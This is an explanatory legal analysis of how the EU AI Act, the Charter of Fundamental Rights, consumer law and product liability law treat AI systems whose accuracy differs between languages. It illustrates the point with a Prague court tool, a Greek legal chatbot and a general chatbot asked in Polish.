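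Article 10 also requires providers to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and to take appropriate measures against them. This could matter when speakers of different languages depend on the same system. If a Czech court's tool summarises letters written in Czech accurately but makes mistakes with those in Polish, a Polish-speaking party may be at a disadvantage. Whether that amounts to prohibited discrimination depends on other laws.

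The Act's only explicit consistency requirement is in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". This refers to consistency over time. A tool that was right 90% of the time in English and 75% of the time in Czech for five years would have performed consistently, although a regulator could still decide that 75% is too low for a court.

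The same article requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies". Its examples of remedies are backups and fail-safe plans, which suggests that lawmakers had technical breakdowns in mind, though contradictory answers in Czech and English could arguably count as inconsistencies too. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, apart from any question of language.

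The rules on instructions for use may be more helpful. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must tell deployers how accurate the system is, how it measured this, and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect accuracy. Suppose a provider sells a tool to courts in five countries, and the tool scores 95% in four languages and 70% in Czech. With equal numbers of test questions, the average is

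(4 × 95 + 70) / 5 = 90%

A court in Prague that saw only the 90% figure would expect an error rate of 10%, but the rate in Czech would be 30%. Language is a known circumstance that affects accuracy, so the provider should disclose the lower Czech figure. This is also an interpretation, but leaving the figure out would be hard to defend.

Disclosure is limited, however, because the instructions go to the court and not to the people whose cases it decides. A disclosed figure is also unreliable if the test behind it is flawed, as the scoring error over Czech accents in *Multi-Legal-Bench* showed.

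### General-purpose models and their code of practice

A general-purpose AI model can serve many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Article 53 of the Act requires its provider to do four things:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
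- publish a summary of the content used to train the model

Poor performance in Greek is a limitation, so a company building a Greek chatbot could reasonably expect the model's provider to disclose it. But Article 53 does not require the provider to test the model in Greek, and a provider that has not done so may have little to disclose.

Under the Commission's template for the training summary, providers describe the linguistic characteristics of the data. A general description can leave out how much of the data is in each language. For example, a provider could accurately list Polish as a training language for both Llama 2 and the encoder in *MrBERT*, even though Polish made up less than 1% of the training data for each.

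Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to things like public safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

These duties are more relevant to dangerous requests than to legal advice, since an incorrect answer about a Polish lease is much less likely to count as a systemic risk. A model's safeguards can be much weaker in one language than in another, as Olmo 3.1's were in Greek. Article 55 does not say which languages to test, but it requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art. English-only tests seem unlikely to meet that standard for a model offered throughout the EU.

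The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. It is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The code sets no minimum accuracy for any language and does not require a model's answers or refusals to match across languages.

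Following the code is also weaker proof of compliance than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard the EU has formally recognised. According to the European Parliament's research service, only harmonised standards give a provider a legal presumption of compliance.

*It's complicated* (2025), which compares the Act with technical definitions of fairness, finds that most of the Act's non-discrimination rules target only high-risk systems.

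### A court in Prague

The list of sensitive purposes includes helping a judicial authority research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a case. The reason given in *Recital 61* of the Act is the risk of bias, error and opacity in decisions that affect the right to a fair trial.

Not every research tool qualifies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish between finding legal sources and drawing conclusions from them. Applied to a court in Prague, the Commission's examples lead to different results for different tools:

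- A tool that searches Czech judgments by keyword or area of law is a search engine and is not high-risk.
- A public database that also accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises judgments is on the list but exempt, because it performs only a narrow procedural task.
- A tool that reads the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, with no exemption.

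Software that sorts incoming claims by type would usually be exempt too, unless it also recommends whether to admit a claim. Ovcharov tested a similar task in Czech, and models' scores differed widely. A court could therefore buy a poor sorting tool without the provider having to declare how accurate it is in Czech.

From 2 December 2027, the provider of the tool that applies precedents will have to meet the rules on data, accuracy and instructions. The court, as deployer, will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool and, because it is a public body, assess the tool's likely effect on fundamental rights before using it. That assessment would be a natural place to examine how the tool handles evidence in Slovak, Polish or Ukrainian, although the Act does not mention this.

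A judge might instead paste a case file into a general chatbot. That alone would not make the chatbot high-risk, because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended. The European Commission's draft adds that the circumstances in which a court uses a system are not decisive. But under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the court's management set up a general chatbot to analyse case files, the court might have to show that the chatbot was accurate enough in Czech. It is uncertain how far a court can go before it takes on these duties.

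The guidelines may change. The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. It does not appear to have adopted one yet. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but national authorities are expected to follow them.

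### A legal chatbot in Greek

Suppose a company in Thessaloniki sells tenants, small businesses and lawyers a chatbot that answers questions about Greek law in Greek. The chatbot is not high-risk under the Commission's draft, because none of these customers is a judicial authority or acts on behalf of one. The draft expressly excludes systems that parties and their lawyers use, even to prepare documents for a court.

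As a result, the lawyers on both sides of a case could rely on an AI tool that no one has tested in Greek, while a similar tool for the judge would need suitable data and a declared level of accuracy. The distinction makes some sense because the judge decides the case and can correct the lawyers, but that doesn't protect a tenant who never goes to court.

The company's main duty under the Act is to make sure users know they are talking to an AI. According to the European Commission, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The information must be clear, so a notice in English would probably not be enough for a chatbot aimed at Greek speakers, but this too is an interpretation. The company must also support its staff's understanding of AI. It can ask the provider of the underlying model about the model's limitations, but the Act does not require the company to test the model's Greek.

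The classification would depend on the customer. A version sold to an arbitration body to help it decide disputes with legal effect would be high-risk, but the same company's chatbot would not be if a Greek court put it on its website to help visitors. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples, places such court chatbots outside the high-risk list even though they may tell people about deadlines and available remedies. If a court's chatbot gave the wrong deadline in one language, a tenant could lose a case as a result.

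### A general chatbot asked in Polish

Suppose someone in Poznań asks a general chatbot in Polish how much notice an employer must give. The chatbot gives a wrong answer, although it answers the same question about Polish law correctly in English. The provider has not breached any rule on accuracy, because Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems and a general chatbot is not intended for any of the purposes the Act lists as high-risk.

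The provider must tell the user that the chatbot is an AI. If it also developed the model, it must meet the duties for general-purpose models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees those models, can then supervise both the model and the chatbot. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the omnibus expanded the office's enforcement role. But none of the duties the office can enforce requires the Polish answer to be correct.

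| Example | Duties in December 2026 | Added on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that applies precedents for a Prague court | Provider and court: support staff's understanding of AI | Provider: suitable data, accuracy, instructions. Court: follow instructions, oversee the tool, assess effects on rights |
| Greek legal chatbot for tenants and lawyers | Company: disclose that it is an AI, support staff's understanding of AI | None |
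| General chatbot asked in Polish | Provider: the same, plus documentation, copyright policy and training summary for its model | None |

The Act's requirements apply even less to value judgments. A chatbot could condemn abortion in Polish and defend it in English without breaching any of these duties. Elections are a partial exception, because systems intended to influence how people vote are on the high-risk list. The Commission's examples include an AI that asks voters for their views and recommends the closest party. From December 2027, the provider of such a system in Poland would have to consider whether its Polish data was suitable. The list does not cover a chatbot that gives neutral information about polling places, and it probably does not cover a general chatbot that a voter happens to ask for advice.

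### What other EU law adds

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit about language than the AI Act. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination based on language, and Article 22 requires the EU to respect linguistic diversity. But the Charter binds only EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it would be easier to use against a court or ministry that offers a poor chatbot than against the company that built the chatbot.

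The Court of Justice has sometimes applied the Charter between private parties. In its 2018 *Egenberger* judgment, it let a job applicant rely on the Charter's ban on religious discrimination in a claim against a church organisation. It does not appear to have extended this reasoning to language. EU directives prohibit sellers of goods and services from discriminating by ethnic origin, and a member of Czechia's Polish minority could argue that poor service in Polish has that effect. The argument would be difficult for a Pole in Warsaw, who would have to compare the service with what English speakers receive in another country.

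Birnie (2025) explains in *No language left behind* that the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages covers languages that differ from a state's official ones, so it can protect Polish in Czechia but not in Poland. The Charter also predates the rise of the internet. Birnie finds a significant gap in European law on the inclusion of minority languages in AI, and argues that the official languages of smaller states face similar problems.

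Consumer law offers more practical help. The directive on unfair commercial practices prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics. If the company in Thessaloniki advertises reliable answers for all Greek speakers but has tested only questions about Greece, a customer in Nicosia could have a good case. The directive on digital content requires a service to match its description and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect. It covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money. A customer can ask the provider to correct the fault and, if that fails, ask for a lower price or an end to the contract.

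These two directives protect people when a company delivers less than it promises, but they don't require equal quality in every language. A company can avoid liability for a misleading claim by stating that its chatbot is less reliable in Greek, although the service must still be of reasonable quality.

EU consumer law already has an explicit rule about languages. If a trader deals with a customer in a language that is not official where the trader is based, any after-sales service must be available in that language, unless the trader clearly said otherwise before the sale. A similar rule for AI could require a chatbot's provider to disclose which languages it has tested.

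A new directive on product liability will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person can claim compensation for harm from a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A worker who accepts too short a notice period because of a chatbot's answer in Polish could not claim under the directive, because the worker has lost only wages.

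Physical harm caused by wrong legal information is a harder case. Suppose a chatbot, answering in Polish, wrongly told a patient that Polish law bans abortion even when her life is in danger. If she stayed away from the hospital and suffered an injury, the directive would cover that type of injury, but she would still have to show that the software was defective and caused it.

The company could argue that the directive covers software but not information. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product after a reader followed its advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours and suffered a toxic reaction. The advice should have said minutes, but the Court held that the fault lay in the advice and not in the paper it was printed on. That ruling applied the old directive, and unlike a newspaper, a chatbot's software generates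 the advice itself. Courts have not yet decided whether this difference matters.

### Is uneven quality unequal treatment?

Some people who get poor answers in their own language have no good alternative. A Polish speaker could in theory ask in English, but Birnie cites a 2013 estimate that fewer than 10% of people in the EU were willing or able to use online services in English. Those who can are more likely to be well educated. Mor (2025) argues in *It's a Global Village (If You Speak the Right Language)* that gaps in language technology compound older inequalities between speakers of different languages.

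Users may also not know they are getting worse service. ECNL (2025), a European civil rights organisation, quotes a warning in US government guidance that people may wrongly trust a system to work equally well for every group, and that those it serves badly could end up worse off than with no system at all. For example, a tenant who trusts a fluent but wrong answer in Greek may never call the tenants' association that would have corrected it.

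Answers have to vary with national law, which is the main objection to requiring consistency across languages. Equal treatment in EU law allows for this variation, since it means treating similar situations alike and different situations differently. The objection therefore rules out requiring identical answers, but not requiring equally accurate ones, which a researcher would check against each country's own law.

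Accuracy raises a different difficulty, because language may be responsible for only a small part of the gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions about Irish law correctly in English, 72% of questions about Polish law in English, and 70% of the same Polish questions in Polish. A person in Dublin gets answers that are 20 points more accurate than those a person in Warsaw gets. Of these 20 points,

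- 90 − 72 = 18 come from the country whose law the question is about
- 72 − 70 = 2 come from the language of the question

The numbers are invented, but the Saudi study of data protection law found a similar pattern. A ban on discrimination by language would cover only 2 of the 20 points that harm the person in Warsaw.

The Court of Justice has also been reluctant to recognise a general right to equal treatment of languages. In 2003 it rejected the Dutch lawyer Christina Kik's challenge to the EU trade mark office's use of five languages. It found that citizens have no general right to a version in their own language of everything that might affect their interests. If a public office may limit its languages for practical reasons, a private company could probably justify some difference in quality between languages.

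A strict duty could also leave users of smaller languages with less choice. If a company had to make its chatbot as accurate in Maltese as in English, withdrawing Maltese might be the cheapest way to comply. A duty to measure and publish accuracy by language would carry less of this risk, and it would help people decide when to ask a lawyer instead of a chatbot.

A stronger duty is easiest to justify when a public body provides the service. If a Greek ministry replaces its telephone advisers with a chatbot, citizens depend on the chatbot, and the Charter is more likely to apply. Soltan, Rousi and Ruiz Rosendo (2025), in *Language, Law and Rights*, call it an open question whether the AI Act can deal with inequalities between languages that older human rights law has not resolved.

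### Standards and official tests

Technical standards could make the Act's general wording more specific. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on how providers should manage quality, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by then.

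No harmonised standard therefore specifies how a provider should test accuracy in Czech, how many questions to use or how large a gap between languages is acceptable. The Commission's draft examples for courts do not resolve this either, because none depends on the language a tool works in.

The EU took part in the joint multilingual test led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, but that test covered safety, not the accuracy of legal information. No national authority appears to have published a comparison of a chatbot's legal answers in English with those in Polish, Czech or Greek.

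Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. This gives it a reason to organise a benchmark of paired legal questions in all 24 official EU languages, with answers checked by lawyers in each country.
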